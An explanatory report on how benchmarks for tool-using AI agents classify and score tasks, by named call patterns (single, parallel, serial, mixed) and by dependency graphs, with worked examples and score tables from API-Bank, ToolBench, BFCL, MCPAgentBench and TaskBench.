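# Single, parallel, serial and multi-step tool calls: how benchmarks classify tasks for tool-using AI agents

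## Tool calls, steps and dependencies

A language model on its own only produces text. It can't check tomorrow's weather or buy a ticket, and its knowledge ends with its training data. Developers therefore give the model tools, which are ordinary software that runs at the model's request, such as a weather lookup, a database query or a booking system. An AI agent is a model that works through a task with tools, choosing each step based on what they return. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to early systems that gave a model a web browser, a calculator or a translator. Early benchmarks checked whether a model could write a valid function call, while later ones check whether an agent completes a whole task.

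A task often takes several tool calls, some of which can be independent while others need the result of an earlier call. Benchmark designers often sort tasks by these relations, but in different ways. Some name the pattern of calls, some measure the dependencies, some check only the final result, and some measure the time and money that a given order of calls takes. Many papers use more than one of these approaches.

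### How a call works

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange between model and tool into five stages. First, an application sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. Each description gives the function's name, what it does and when to use it, and a schema, a formal list of the arguments it accepts. The model can then reply with a tool call instead of prose. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the model returns the name `get_weather` and the argument `location` with the value Paris. The application runs the function, then sends the result, say 25 degrees, back to the model together with everything that came before. Finally, the model writes its answer or returns another tool call, which the application handles in the same way.

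According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the application runs the tool calls rather than the model, and each call has an identifier so that the application can match results to calls when several are in progress. In a benchmark, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its calls and records them is called the harness.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that gives developers a common format for offering tools. An MCP server lists each tool with a name, a description and an input schema, and an application calls a tool by sending its name and arguments.

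### Calls, steps and turns

A tool call is one request by a model to run a named function with given arguments. A step is one model response, including all the tool calls the model makes before seeing any of their results. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the next user message. The numbers of turns, steps and calls can differ because a turn can contain several steps and a step can contain several calls.

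Two examples in Google's *Thought signatures* show how dependencies between calls affect the number of steps. In the first, a user asks for the weather in Paris and London, and the model issues two calls in one step because neither needs the other's result. In the second, a user asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if it is late, a taxi two hours before departure. This takes two steps with one call each, because the model needs the new departure time from the first call, 12 PM, to request a taxi for 10 AM. Each exchange fits in a single turn. Google also counts the final text reply as a step, but this report counts only responses that contain a call.

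Publishers use these terms differently, and "turn" is the most confusing. When OpenAI describes a model calling several functions in a single turn, "turn" means one response, which is a step as defined above. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for conversations, and its multi-turn tasks require the agent to consider the earlier exchange as well as the current request. In this second sense, a "multi-turn" task may need only one call per user message, and an agent may take ten steps to answer a single message.

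The number of calls in a step depends on the agent's settings as well as the task. By default, Anthropic's model Claude may issue several calls in one response, but Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* documents a setting that limits it to one. OpenAI offers a similar setting. The way an application returns results also has an effect. If it returns the results of simultaneous calls in separate messages instead of a single one, Claude becomes less likely to issue simultaneous calls later in the conversation. A benchmark harness with this formatting error would understate how readily an agent makes simultaneous calls.

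### Data dependency and order dependency

A data dependency exists when a call needs a value that only an earlier call's result can supply. In an example from Google, a user asks for the temperature "in my current location". The model first calls a function that returns the location, then passes that location to a weather function. Such chains are common in practice. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026) describes government services in which even a simple question often requires the agent to look up an official code before it can request the record it wants.

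An order dependency exists when one call must run after another but doesn't use its output. Suppose an agent has to save a file as `report.txt` and then email it to a colleague. The agent chose the file name, so it could write both calls immediately. But if the email call runs first, there will be no file to attach, or the call will attach an older version.

The difference affects how many steps a task takes. Anthropic lets the developer choose whether to run the calls in a response simultaneously or in sequence. If the harness runs them in the order listed, the save and the email can share a step. If it runs them simultaneously, the email may fail because the file doesn't exist yet. The harness then reports the error, and Claude can issue the call again in its next response, which adds a step. Calls with a data dependency need separate steps either way, because the agent has to see the first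 result before it can write the next call (unless it guesses the value).

Tool designers can turn an order dependency into a data dependency. Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had sessions, which let a server keep data from earlier calls on the same connection. A shop could store the customer's basket in the session, so a call to add an item only had to come after the call that created the basket. MCP's July release dropped sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To keep track of a basket, a shop now returns an identifier, `basket_id`, which the model passes with every later call. The order dependency has become a data dependency, although the customer's request is the same. Designers can also remove a dependency entirely by following OpenAI's advice to merge functions that always run in sequence. The pattern of calls therefore depends on both the request and the available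 tools.

### A train to Oslo or Rome

A user asks an agent, "Book a train to whichever of Oslo and Rome is warmer tomorrow." The agent has one tool that returns tomorrow's forecast for a city and another that books a train to a destination. It needs three calls: a forecast for Oslo, a forecast for Rome and a booking.

A dependency graph is a loop-free diagram whose nodes are calls and whose arrows are dependencies. In the graph for this request, an arrow runs from each forecast, Oslo and Rome, to the booking. No arrow connects the forecasts, since neither uses the other's output. The booking has a data dependency on both forecasts because its destination comes from comparing the two temperatures.

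Depth and width describe the graph's shape. Depth is the number of calls on the longest dependent chain, which here is 2: a forecast, then the booking. Width is the largest number of calls that can run at once, which is also 2 because the two forecasts can run together.

An agent can finish in two steps by requesting both forecasts in its first response, then comparing the results and booking the train in its second. An agent that makes one call at a time takes three steps, even though the task's graph is no deeper. If every arrow is a data dependency and the agent makes each necessary call once, without guessing, a task with *n* calls and depth *d* takes at least *d* steps and at most *n*. If a setting allows no more than *k* calls per response, the task also takes at least *n*/*k* steps, rounded up.

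Depth and width can grow separately. With ten candidate cities, the request needs eleven calls and has width 10, but its depth is still 2, and two steps are still enough. If there are two cities but the booking tool accepts only a station code, an agent that looks up the code for the warmer city makes four calls. The graph then has depth 3, so the agent needs at least three steps.

Simpler versions of the request fall into the other common categories. A single task needs only one tool call. A parallel task needs several independent calls, which the agent can issue in the same step. In a serial task, each call after the first depends on the one before. The full train request is a mixed task because it combines parallel and serial calls.

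| Category | Request | Calls | Depth | Width | Fewest steps | Steps at one call per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | How warm will Oslo be tomorrow? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel | How warm will Oslo and Rome be tomorrow? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serial | Book a train to Rome if it will be above 15 degrees there tomorrow, and to Oslo otherwise. | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | Book a train to whichever of Oslo and Rome is warmer tomorrow. | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

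The parallel and serial requests both need two calls, and an agent that makes one call at a time takes two steps on each. The step counts in that agent's log therefore don't show which task has a dependency. The dependency appears in the graph, which describes the task regardless of how an agent carries it out.

Papers classify these tasks differently. They often call mixed tasks "multi-step" or "multi-tool", but neither label is precise, because a serial task also takes several steps and a parallel task can use two different tools. Xu and colleagues divide single-turn requests into sequential ones, parallel ones and ones that require no tool. The train request is neither purely sequential nor purely parallel by their definitions. Kim and colleagues have a separate group for mixtures among the examples they use to train their models. The no-tool category is useful because an agent also makes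 a mistake when it calls a tool unnecessarily, such as a weather service when the user has only said thank you.

### From a task to a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. In Inspect, evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, each item pairs an input with a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for grading. For agents that use tools, the target may include a reference solution, meaning the tool calls that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct. Kim and colleagues call their reference calls "golden actions". Experts in each field wrote them, another expert checked them, and the team then ran them against the live services.

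The reference solution for the train request would list the two forecast calls and a booking to the warmer city. With a live weather service, the warmer city can change from day to day. A designer can fix the forecasts in a simulated service, or have the scoring software determine the right destination from the forecasts returned.

Most benchmarks of this kind also need distractors, which are tools that the harness provides but the task doesn't require. An agent with only a forecast tool and a booking tool hardly has to choose. Adding tools for today's weather, flights and hotels means it has to read the descriptions carefully, but doesn't change the dependency graph. Tool choice also matters in practice outside benchmarks. OpenAI advises developers to keep the initial set of functions small to improve accuracy, and suggests fewer than 20 as a rough target.

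Designers have a reason to want more than one overall score. Two agents could each score 20 out of 40 on a benchmark with ten tasks in each of the four categories, yet fail different tasks. One handles simultaneous calls well but never manages to use one call's result in the next, so it passes only the single and parallel tasks. The other follows chains reliably but forgets one lookup whenever it needs two independent ones, so it passes only the single and serial tasks. A developer who saw only the total would not know that the two agents need different repairs.

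A task can also have several scores. Kim and colleagues grade the agent's calls and, depending on the task, its final answer, the state it left the system in, or both. They found that grading the calls alone was not enough. An agent might make all three reference calls for the train request, then book a second ticket by mistake and charge the customer twice. Another might get its forecasts from a different weather tool and still buy the right ticket. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, and the grader has to check that the reservation exists in the database.

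## The first view: label each task by the pattern of calls it needs

Named categories are the simplest way to show where an agent fails. The benchmark's designers decide which calls each task needs, label the task accordingly (as single, parallel or serial, for example), and report a score for each label, which developers can read without a diagram. Some designers also treat each score as a measure of a particular ability, such as multi-step reasoning for serial tasks.

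All of this depends on everyone using the labels in the same way. Since 2023, however, designers have used similar labels to describe the number of calls, the number of tools on offer and, in one early benchmark, how the agent finds its tools.

### Levels and tool groups from 2023

Two benchmarks from 2023 used early versions of these labels. Researchers still use both, but the original scores are only of historical interest because the models tested are long obsolete.

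Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) began *API-Bank* by interviewing more than 500 people who were interested in adding tools to a language model. An API (application programming interface) is a set of requests that one program accepts from another, and papers at the time often wrote "API" where later ones write "tool". Some interviewees had two or three APIs in mind, while others had hundreds, more than would fit in a model's input. They also differed in how they wanted to make requests. Some were willing to break a request into small questions that each needed one call, while others wanted to make the whole request and let the model decide which calls to make.

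A task can involve few or many APIs and need one or several calls, which gives four kinds of task. Li and colleagues found the two kinds with few APIs about equally difficult, because a model that can see every API has little trouble planning several calls, so they merged them and kept three levels. At the first, "call", the model calls APIs whose descriptions it already has. At the second, "retrieve and call", it has to find one API and call it. At the third, "plan, retrieve and call", it has to find and call several APIs to satisfy one request.

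To find an API, the model calls a search tool with a few keywords, and the tool returns the API whose description matches them most closely. Li and colleagues required a search before each call to another API, so even a "retrieve and call" task takes two calls. The second depends on the first, because the model can't write a call to a function it hasn't seen. This makes it a serial task, though not labeled as one, and the third level only makes the chain longer.

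The test set had 73 working APIs and 314 dialogues, with 214 at the first level and 50 at each of the others. For the third level, annotators recorded a sequential chain of calls. No level was specifically for independent calls, and the instructions to the models ruled out simultaneous ones. GPT-4 sometimes issued several calls at once anyway, and the scoring software couldn't parse them. Li and colleagues blame these simultaneous calls, which later benchmarks reward, for the formatting errors that made up 18% of GPT-4's failures.

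The levels did help explain the scores. Overall, GPT-4 got 60% of its calls right and the older GPT-3.5 got 47%. The models were within five points of each other at the first two levels, but at the third, which added planning, GPT-4 scored 70% and GPT-3.5 only 22%. Li and colleagues regarded the third level as the most difficult, yet GPT-4 scored higher on it than on either of the others.

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, sorted the tasks in their ToolBench benchmark by where the tools came from. They collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where one "tool" can contain several APIs. They then sampled combinations of APIs and had ChatGPT write requests that would need them. Requests in group I1 use a single tool. Those in I2 use tools from the same broad category, such as finance or weather, and those in I3 use tools from the same collection, which can span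 categories. *ToolWeaver*, which still used the three groups in January 2026, gives the example of a trip-planning collection with flights, hotels and maps. For I2 and I3, Qin and colleagues sampled two to five tools at a time and up to three APIs from each.

A "single-tool" task in ToolBench can therefore need several calls. An agent might request two forecasts from one weather tool in parallel, or it might make serial calls, looking up a city's code in that tool and then using the code to request a forecast. Both tasks would belong to I1. The groups indicate how widely an agent must look for its tools, but not which pattern of calls a task needs.

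Qin and colleagues did not specify the pattern because they considered it infeasible to record one correct solution for each test task. The marketplace's APIs changed over time, and a request could have endless solutions. They used ChatGPT to judge the attempts instead, and its pass-or-fail decisions agreed with those of human annotators 87% of the time.

### The four single-turn categories of BFCL

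*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that has become a standard test of function calling. Its four single-turn categories classify tasks by how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it should make. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) gives an example of each category.

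A Simple task offers one function and needs one call. For example, a user asks for the chance of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a biased die that lands on six 60% of the time. The model gets a function for calculating such probabilities and has to fill in the three numbers.

A Multiple task also needs one call, but the model has to choose which function to use. The example is a similar question about a fair die, but the model is also given a weather function. According to *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), these tasks provide two to four functions.

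Parallel tasks need several independent calls to the same function. For example, a request to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify needs two calls to the function that plays music. In a Parallel Multiple task, the model has to choose among functions and make several calls, for instance to get the weather in Ottawa and the probability of five wins in ten attempts.

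Popescu and colleagues point out that none of the four categories contains a dependency between calls. The model writes all its calls before it sees any result, so serial tasks don't fit any of these categories. According to the project's package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the third version added multi-turn and multi-step tasks, whose scoring also checks the state of a simulated system.

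### How BFCL compares calls

BFCL can check a single-turn call without running the function. The scoring software parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which stores the function's name and each argument separately, and compares it with the accepted answer. The comparison covers the functions, their parameters and the parameters' types (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026). Patil and colleagues designed the method to be quick and reliable, and to work for thousands of functions.

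Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial version of the benchmark for the Inspect software, reproduces the full entry for the biased die. The entry comes from a companion set in which the harness can also run the functions. The accepted call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and the schema requires whole numbers for `n` and `k` and a decimal for `p`. A structural check would accept the three arguments in any order but would reject `p=60`, a mistake a model could easily make when the user has written "60%".

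In parallel cases, the order of the calls doesn't matter either, because the checker searches all of the model's calls for a match to each accepted call. In the Spotify example, the model can list Maroon 5 first, but it fails if it gives Maroon 5 the 20 minutes meant for Taylor Swift.

Researchers who write their own checkers for BFCL tasks keep this rule. The checker in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) sorts the calls before comparing them, unless the task's record marks their order as important. It then requires an exact match, so a model that made an extra third call would fail the Spotify task. *UniACE* (2026) instead has a language model count the calls and then match them as unordered sets.

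A model judge costs money and can give different verdicts on different runs. BFCL's fixed rules avoid both problems, which *Notation Matters* (2026) counts as an advantage. But the rules also produce errors. *Switchcraft* (2026) documents correct calls that the BFCL checker marked as wrong, and had to add corrections.

### What category scores can reveal

Popescu and colleagues' results illustrate how useful the labels can be. They trained several small models on the same function-calling examples and tested them on BFCL. The models included Ouro-2.6B, a "looped" model that passes its input through the same layers several times before producing each word, and Qwen3-4B, which has the usual design.

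| Model after the same training | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel Multiple | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 92.3 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.3 | 87.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 56.7 |

In the category scores, Qwen3-4B matched Ouro-2.6B at choosing a function and filling in the arguments, but it almost always failed when a request needed more than one call. The overall scores alone make it look much weaker in general. Its size didn't cause these failures, because the version its developer had already trained to follow instructions scored 87.5% on Parallel tasks.

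The overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. The printed figures fit a weighting of 40% for Simple tasks and 20% for each of the other categories. Equal weights would lower Qwen3-4B's score from 56.7% to 47.3% with no change in its behavior.

Developers use the categories in this way. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models built mainly for Polish. On BFCL's "live" tasks, which come from users, the models scored between 73% and 77% in the Simple category, but the report gives a figure of only 44% for Parallel. It identifies parallel calls as the area that most needed work.

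### One label, two meanings

In BFCL, "Multiple" means the model is offered several functions, but it still makes only one call. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a documentation page for developers running the benchmark, wrongly describes the category as "multiple function calls in sequence per test case". *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) makes a similar mistake, pairing the Simple and Multiple categories with "single-call and multi-call accuracy". Popescu and colleagues include an explicit warning about the name because of this likely confusion.

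Qwen3-4B scored 87% on Multiple tasks in the table above. Popescu and colleagues also tested it on NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, and it reached the right answer only 6% of the time. A developer who relied on NVIDIA's description would wrongly conclude from the 87% score that the model handles chains of calls well.

### MCPAgentBench: a label, a number of calls and an ability

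*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) applies the approach more thoroughly. It uses tool definitions written for the Model Context Protocol. Three of its four labels specify an exact number of calls, and most of the label descriptions also state what the label is meant to test.

A single-tool task needs one call and tests whether the agent can understand the tools and select the right one. A dual-tool parallel task needs two independent tools at the same time, which Liu and colleagues treat as a test of breaking a task down and planning in parallel. A dual-tool serial task needs two tools in a particular order and is meant to test multi-step reasoning, planning and keeping track of state. Multi-tool tasks take several steps and may combine parallel and serial calls. Liu and colleagues describe them as more complex but don't name a specific ability they test.

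The definition of a serial task is loose. The second call "may depend" on the output of the first, so two calls that only have to run in a set order would qualify. The multi-tool label is also loose, since it would cover a plain chain of three calls as well as a true mixture.

The table compares the labels of all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Label | What the label means | Pattern of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
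| API-Bank | Call | The model already has the API descriptions | One call or several |
| API-Bank | Retrieve and call | The model searches for one API, then calls it | Serial |
| API-Bank | Plan, retrieve and call | The model searches for and calls several APIs | Serial, with a longer chain |
| ToolBench | I1 (single-tool) | All the APIs belong to one tool | Any |
| ToolBench | I2 (multi-tool) | The tools share a category | Any with several calls |
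| ToolBench | I3 (multi-tool) | The tools share a collection | Any with several calls |
| BFCL | Simple | One function on offer, one call | Single |
| BFCL | Multiple | Two to four functions on offer, one call | Single |
| BFCL | Parallel | Several independent calls to one function | Parallel |
| BFCL | Parallel Multiple | Several functions on offer, several independent calls | Parallel |
| MCPAgentBench | Single-tool | One call | Single |
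| MCPAgentBench | Dual-tool parallel | Two independent calls in the same step | Parallel |
| MCPAgentBench | Dual-tool serial | Two calls in a required order | Serial |
| MCPAgentBench | Multi-tool | Several steps in a logical order | Mixed, or a longer chain |

Even similar labels can mean different things in different benchmarks. A ToolBench "multi-tool" request might need just two independent calls, which MCPAgentBench would label dual-tool parallel. MCPAgentBench always adds distractors, so its single-tool tasks are closer to BFCL's Multiple category than to Simple.

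### How Liu and colleagues built the tasks

The benchmark has 178 tasks in two domains, daily and professional. Daily tasks cover subjects such as entertainment and office work, and professional tasks cover fields such as academic research and software engineering. Each domain has 30 single-tool tasks and 20 of every other type, except that the professional domain has 18 multi-tool tasks.

Liu and colleagues started with more than 20,000 tools from public MCP collections and 841 tasks from existing datasets of user requests and conversations. To match tools to tasks, they first had a language model tag every tool and task without a fixed list of tags. People then merged synonyms and removed ambiguous tags to produce a standard list, and the model retagged everything using only that list. A task and a tool with similar tags became a possible pair.

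Few pairs fitted exactly, so people edited them by hand. They tried to change as little as possible while giving each task a "unique solution", one set of calls that the scoring software could treat as correct. For example, a request to find somewhere warm and book a train there would have many solutions, but an editor could fix that by naming two cities and asking for a train to the warmer one. The editing therefore partly determines the reference solution, and so the task's label.

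The final set uses 141 tools, each on its own local server. A language model such as GPT-4o wrote a simulated version of each tool in Python, keeping the original name, description and parameters. Experts then checked and corrected the code. Because the tools are simulated, an outage or change at an outside service can't affect the scores.

For each task, the harness puts the correct tools in a list with distractors, some unrelated to the task and some easy to confuse with the right tool. In the main experiment, the list had 20 tools, including the correct ones. Liu and colleagues also tested three of the models with lists of different lengths, and scores fell slightly as the list grew.

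The harness records the agent's calls and compares their names and arguments with the reference solution. It compares only the names when a tool could reasonably take different arguments. This avoids penalising an agent for how it words a search query, for instance, but it also lets an agent earn credit for a useless query.

### Two scores, with and without the schedule

MCPAgentBench has two main scores. For the Task Finish Score (TFS), the agent has to make exactly the calls in the reference solution, in any order. The Task Efficiency Finish Score (TEFS) also requires the agent to follow the reference schedule, issuing calls together where the reference has them in parallel and one after another where it has them in series.

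Let *nᵢ* be the number of calls in the reference solution to task *i*. Let *fᵢ* be 1 if the agent makes exactly those calls and 0 if it doesn't, and let *eᵢ* be 1 if it also follows the schedule and 0 otherwise. Summing over all the tasks gives:

TFS = Σ *fᵢnᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

TEFS = Σ *eᵢnᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

For the Oslo or Rome train request, the reference schedule would put both forecasts in the first step and the booking in the second. An agent that follows this schedule gets full credit on both scores. If it requests the forecasts one at a time, it gets full credit on TFS and none on TEFS. The same happens if it guesses that Rome will be warmer, issues all three calls at once and is right. If it makes the three correct calls but also looks up a flight, it gets no credit on either score, because its set of calls no longer matches the reference.

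Both formulas weight tasks by their number of calls. If a benchmark has one single-call task and one four-call task, an agent that solves only the single-call task has solved half the tasks but scores 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An agent that solves only the four-call task scores 80%.

The weighting strongly affects the totals. Liu and colleagues' overall scores are consistent with an average of a little over three calls per multi-tool task. At that average, the 60 single-tool tasks make up a third of the benchmark but only about a sixth of the weight, while the 38 multi-tool tasks make up about a fifth of the benchmark and more than a third of the weight.

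### Scores for eleven models

Liu and colleagues tested eleven models from 2025, with four attempts at each task. The next table gives the average percentage across the eleven models. TFS and TEFS are always equal for single-tool tasks because a single call needs no scheduling.

| Domain and score | Single | Parallel | Serial | Multi-tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, TFS | 90.5 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 48.6 |
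| Daily, TEFS | 90.5 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 23.5 |
| Professional, TFS | 85.2 | 62.4 | 48.6 | 34.8 |
| Professional, TEFS | 85.2 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 17.4 |

These averages come from the rows for the individual models. The averages that Liu and colleagues print differ from them by up to 2.6 points and are consistent with an average over twelve models, so the authors probably included one model that is missing from the tables.

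With TFS, parallel tasks have higher scores than serial ones in both domains. With TEFS, parallel scores drop below serial scores on daily tasks and to about the same level on professional ones. These are averages across models, and results for individual models differ widely. Each figure in the following table is the mean of a model's daily and professional scores.

| Model | Single | Parallel TFS | Parallel TEFS | Serial TFS | Serial TEFS | Multi-tool TFS | Multi-tool TEFS |
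|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 72.5 | 42.5 | 53.9 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.4 | 65.6 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70.0 | 50.6 | 48.1 | 45.0 | 23.1 | 38.1 | 12.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 85.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 75.6 | 62.5 | 47.2 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 16.5 |
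| Kimi K2 Thinking | 88.8 | 66.3 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 46.1 | 31.7 |
| o3 | 91.7 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 46.2 | 16.9 |
| o4-mini | 92.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 25.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 89.2 | 70.6 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 36.9 | 6.3 | 30.8 | 9.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall scores, with a TFS of 71.6 and a TEFS of 57.7. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest TFS, 66.0, but its TEFS was 28.5 points lower, the largest drop of any model. The reason is visible only in the category scores. On serial tasks, o3's two scores were the same, but on parallel tasks it had a TFS of 78.1 and a TEFS of zero. OpenAI's other two models also had a TEFS of zero on parallel tasks, despite a TFS of 65 or more.

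Claude did the reverse, losing nothing on parallel tasks but falling from 72.5 to 42.5 on serial ones. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to how the models issue calls. The OpenAI models made one call at a time, while Claude made calls together wherever it could, including on tasks whose reference solution had them in series. Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking show the same pattern as Claude. Liu and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI models have a significant deficit in parallel tool use, although GPT-5 made exactly the required calls in 65% of its attempts at parallel tasks.

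## The second view: describe each task by its dependency graph

A label such as "multi-tool" can cover very different tasks. An agent that needs four calls might make them in a chain, with each call using the result of the one before, or it might make three independent calls and combine their results in the fourth. Ignoring which tools are used, three calls can form six different dependency graphs, four calls can form 31, and five can form 302. MCPAgentBench's multi-tool label would cover 30 of the 31 four-call graphs, all except the one with no dependencies.

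Popescu and colleagues define a solution as a set of calls and the dependencies between them. The table shows five of the graphs that four calls (A, B, C and D) can form.

| Graph | Dependencies | Arrows | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C → D | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Join | A, B and C each → D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Fork | A → each of B, C and D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Diamond | A → B and C, then both → D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
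| Two pairs | A → B and C → D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The join and the fork have the same numbers in every column, but in the join the agent has to wait for three results and put each one in the right argument of the last call, while in the fork it uses a single result three times. An agent that tends to lose one of several results would fail the join and pass the fork, so a designer needs to record the arrows as well as the depth and width.

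Graphs also let a designer vary one property at a time. To find out whether long chains cause failures, a designer can compare the chain, the diamond and the join, which all have four calls. There is a limit to this, because for a graph with *n* calls, depth *d* and width *w*:

*d* + *w* − 1 ≤ *n* ≤ *d* × *w*

The lower bound holds because a dependent chain and a set of simultaneous calls can share at most one call. With ten calls, a graph of depth 8 can have a width of at most 3, while a graph of depth 2 must have a width of at least 5. Making a graph much deeper without adding calls also makes it narrower.

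A survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), argues that benchmarks for long tasks should test reasoning about graphs. According to the survey, agents often fail by getting the dependencies wrong rather than choosing the wrong tool.

### Single, sequential and graph requests

The approach goes back at least to *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to coordinate specialised models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. ChatGPT split a request into subtasks, chose a model for each one from the models' descriptions, and summarised the results after the models had run. For example, a user might ask for a picture of a girl reading in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, and then for a spoken description of the picture. That takes a chain of four models, which detect the pose, generate the picture, describe it in text and read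 the text aloud.

Shen and colleagues sorted their test requests into single, sequential and graph tasks. For a single task, they checked whether the model had named the right subtask. For a sequential task, they also counted the edits needed to turn the predicted sequence into the reference one. For a graph task, they had GPT-4 judge the plan, because several plans could be valid and comparing with only one would count the others as wrong.

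A judge can accept a sensible plan that nobody expected, but its verdict doesn't show which dependency a model got wrong. A benchmark needs a reference graph for every task to identify those errors.

### Writing a request backwards from a graph

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) produced many reference graphs by starting with each graph and then writing a request for it. The models it tested are obsolete, but benchmark designers still use the method.

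TaskBench starts with a tool graph for each of three domains. Unlike a dependency graph, which shows how the calls in a particular task are connected, a tool graph shows which tools an agent could connect. In the Hugging Face and multimedia domains, an arrow runs from one tool to another if the first outputs a type of data that the second accepts. For example, a transcription tool produces text, so an arrow can run from it to a grammar checker. The Hugging Face graph has 23 tools and 225 arrows, and the multimedia graph has 40 tools and 449 arrows.

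Shen and colleagues then sampled pieces of the tool graph, each with one to ten tools. Each piece was a single node, a chain or a branching graph, which they call a DAG (directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never form a loop). They sampled the three types in the ratio 3:7:8. The types roughly match single, serial and mixed tasks, and none covers a purely parallel task.

GPT-4 then received the sampled piece and wrote a request that would need those tools in that arrangement, a method Shen and colleagues call "back-instruct". In one task, the tools form a chain that downloads an audio file, reduces its noise, adds an effect and splices it with another file. The matching request is for a recording from a web address, with less background noise and 50% reverb, joined to a second recording. GPT-4 also filled in the tools' arguments to complete the reference graph.

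Finally, a language model or a set of rules checked that the completed graph had the same nodes and arrows as the sample, and human experts reviewed the requests.

The arrows improved the requests. Three experts rated a sample of 50 tasks from 1 to 5, along with tasks that GPT-4 had written from a list of tools without arrows. The tasks written from full graphs scored 3.89 for naturalness and 4.01 for complexity, while those written from lists scored 3.44 and 3.27.

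Even so, Shen and colleagues found faults in 18 of 148 randomly chosen tasks, or about 12%. In one faulty task, the user asks for articles about climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and an English translation of any in other languages. The reference graph passes the output of the sentiment analysis to the translator instead of the articles, so a model that translated the articles would lose marks.

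*When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a stricter check for the same method. After one model writes the request, a separate model reads only the request and works out the dependencies. The designers keep the task only if the resulting graph matches the original. They also list every valid order of the calls before the request is written. For the train to Oslo or Rome, the list would have two entries, since either forecast can come first.

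### Scoring a predicted graph

TaskBench compares a model's plan with the reference graph, without running the tools. The node F1 score measures whether the model chose the right tools, and the edge F1 score measures whether it linked them correctly. An edge counts as correct only if the tools at both ends match the reference.

F1 combines two fractions. Precision (*P*) is the share of the predicted items that appear in the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference items that the model predicted. The formula is:

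F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The audio request has four nodes and three arrows in its reference graph:

download → reduce noise → add effect → splice

CodeLlama-13B left out the download. It also passed the noise-reduced recording to the splicing tool as well as to the effects tool, which added a false arrow. The three tools it chose are among the four in the reference, so its node precision is 3/3, its node recall is 3/4 and its node F1 is 0.86. It predicted three arrows, and two of them are among the three in the reference, so its edge precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67.

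GPT-3.5 also left out the download but added no incorrect edges. Its node F1 is also 0.86, and its edge F1 is 0.80 (precision 2/2, recall 2/3). The two models chose the same tools, so only their edge scores differ.

GPT-4 had the best overall results of the ten models in the main comparison.

| Domain | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Gap | Edge F1, chains | Edge F1, branching graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
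| Hugging Face | 81.5 | 54.7 | 26.8 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Multimedia | 90.9 | 69.3 | 21.6 | 69.3 | 71.6 |
| Daily life | 96.9 | 80.5 | 16.4 | 83.5 | 42.0 |

Shen and colleagues say that all models score about 20 points lower on linking tools than on choosing them. GPT-4's average gap is close to this, at 22 points, but the other nine models had larger gaps in every domain. Shen and colleagues conclude that understanding how tools relate is harder than identifying them.

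Part of the gap comes from the scoring, though. A model that misses a tool also loses every arrow attached to it, even if it links the remaining tools correctly. If GPT-4 had missed tools at random and made no other mistakes, its edge F1 would have been roughly the square of its node F1. In the multimedia domain, that would be about 83, but its actual score was 69. By this estimate, wrong links account for 12 or 13 points of the gap in each domain, and missing or wrong tools account for the rest.

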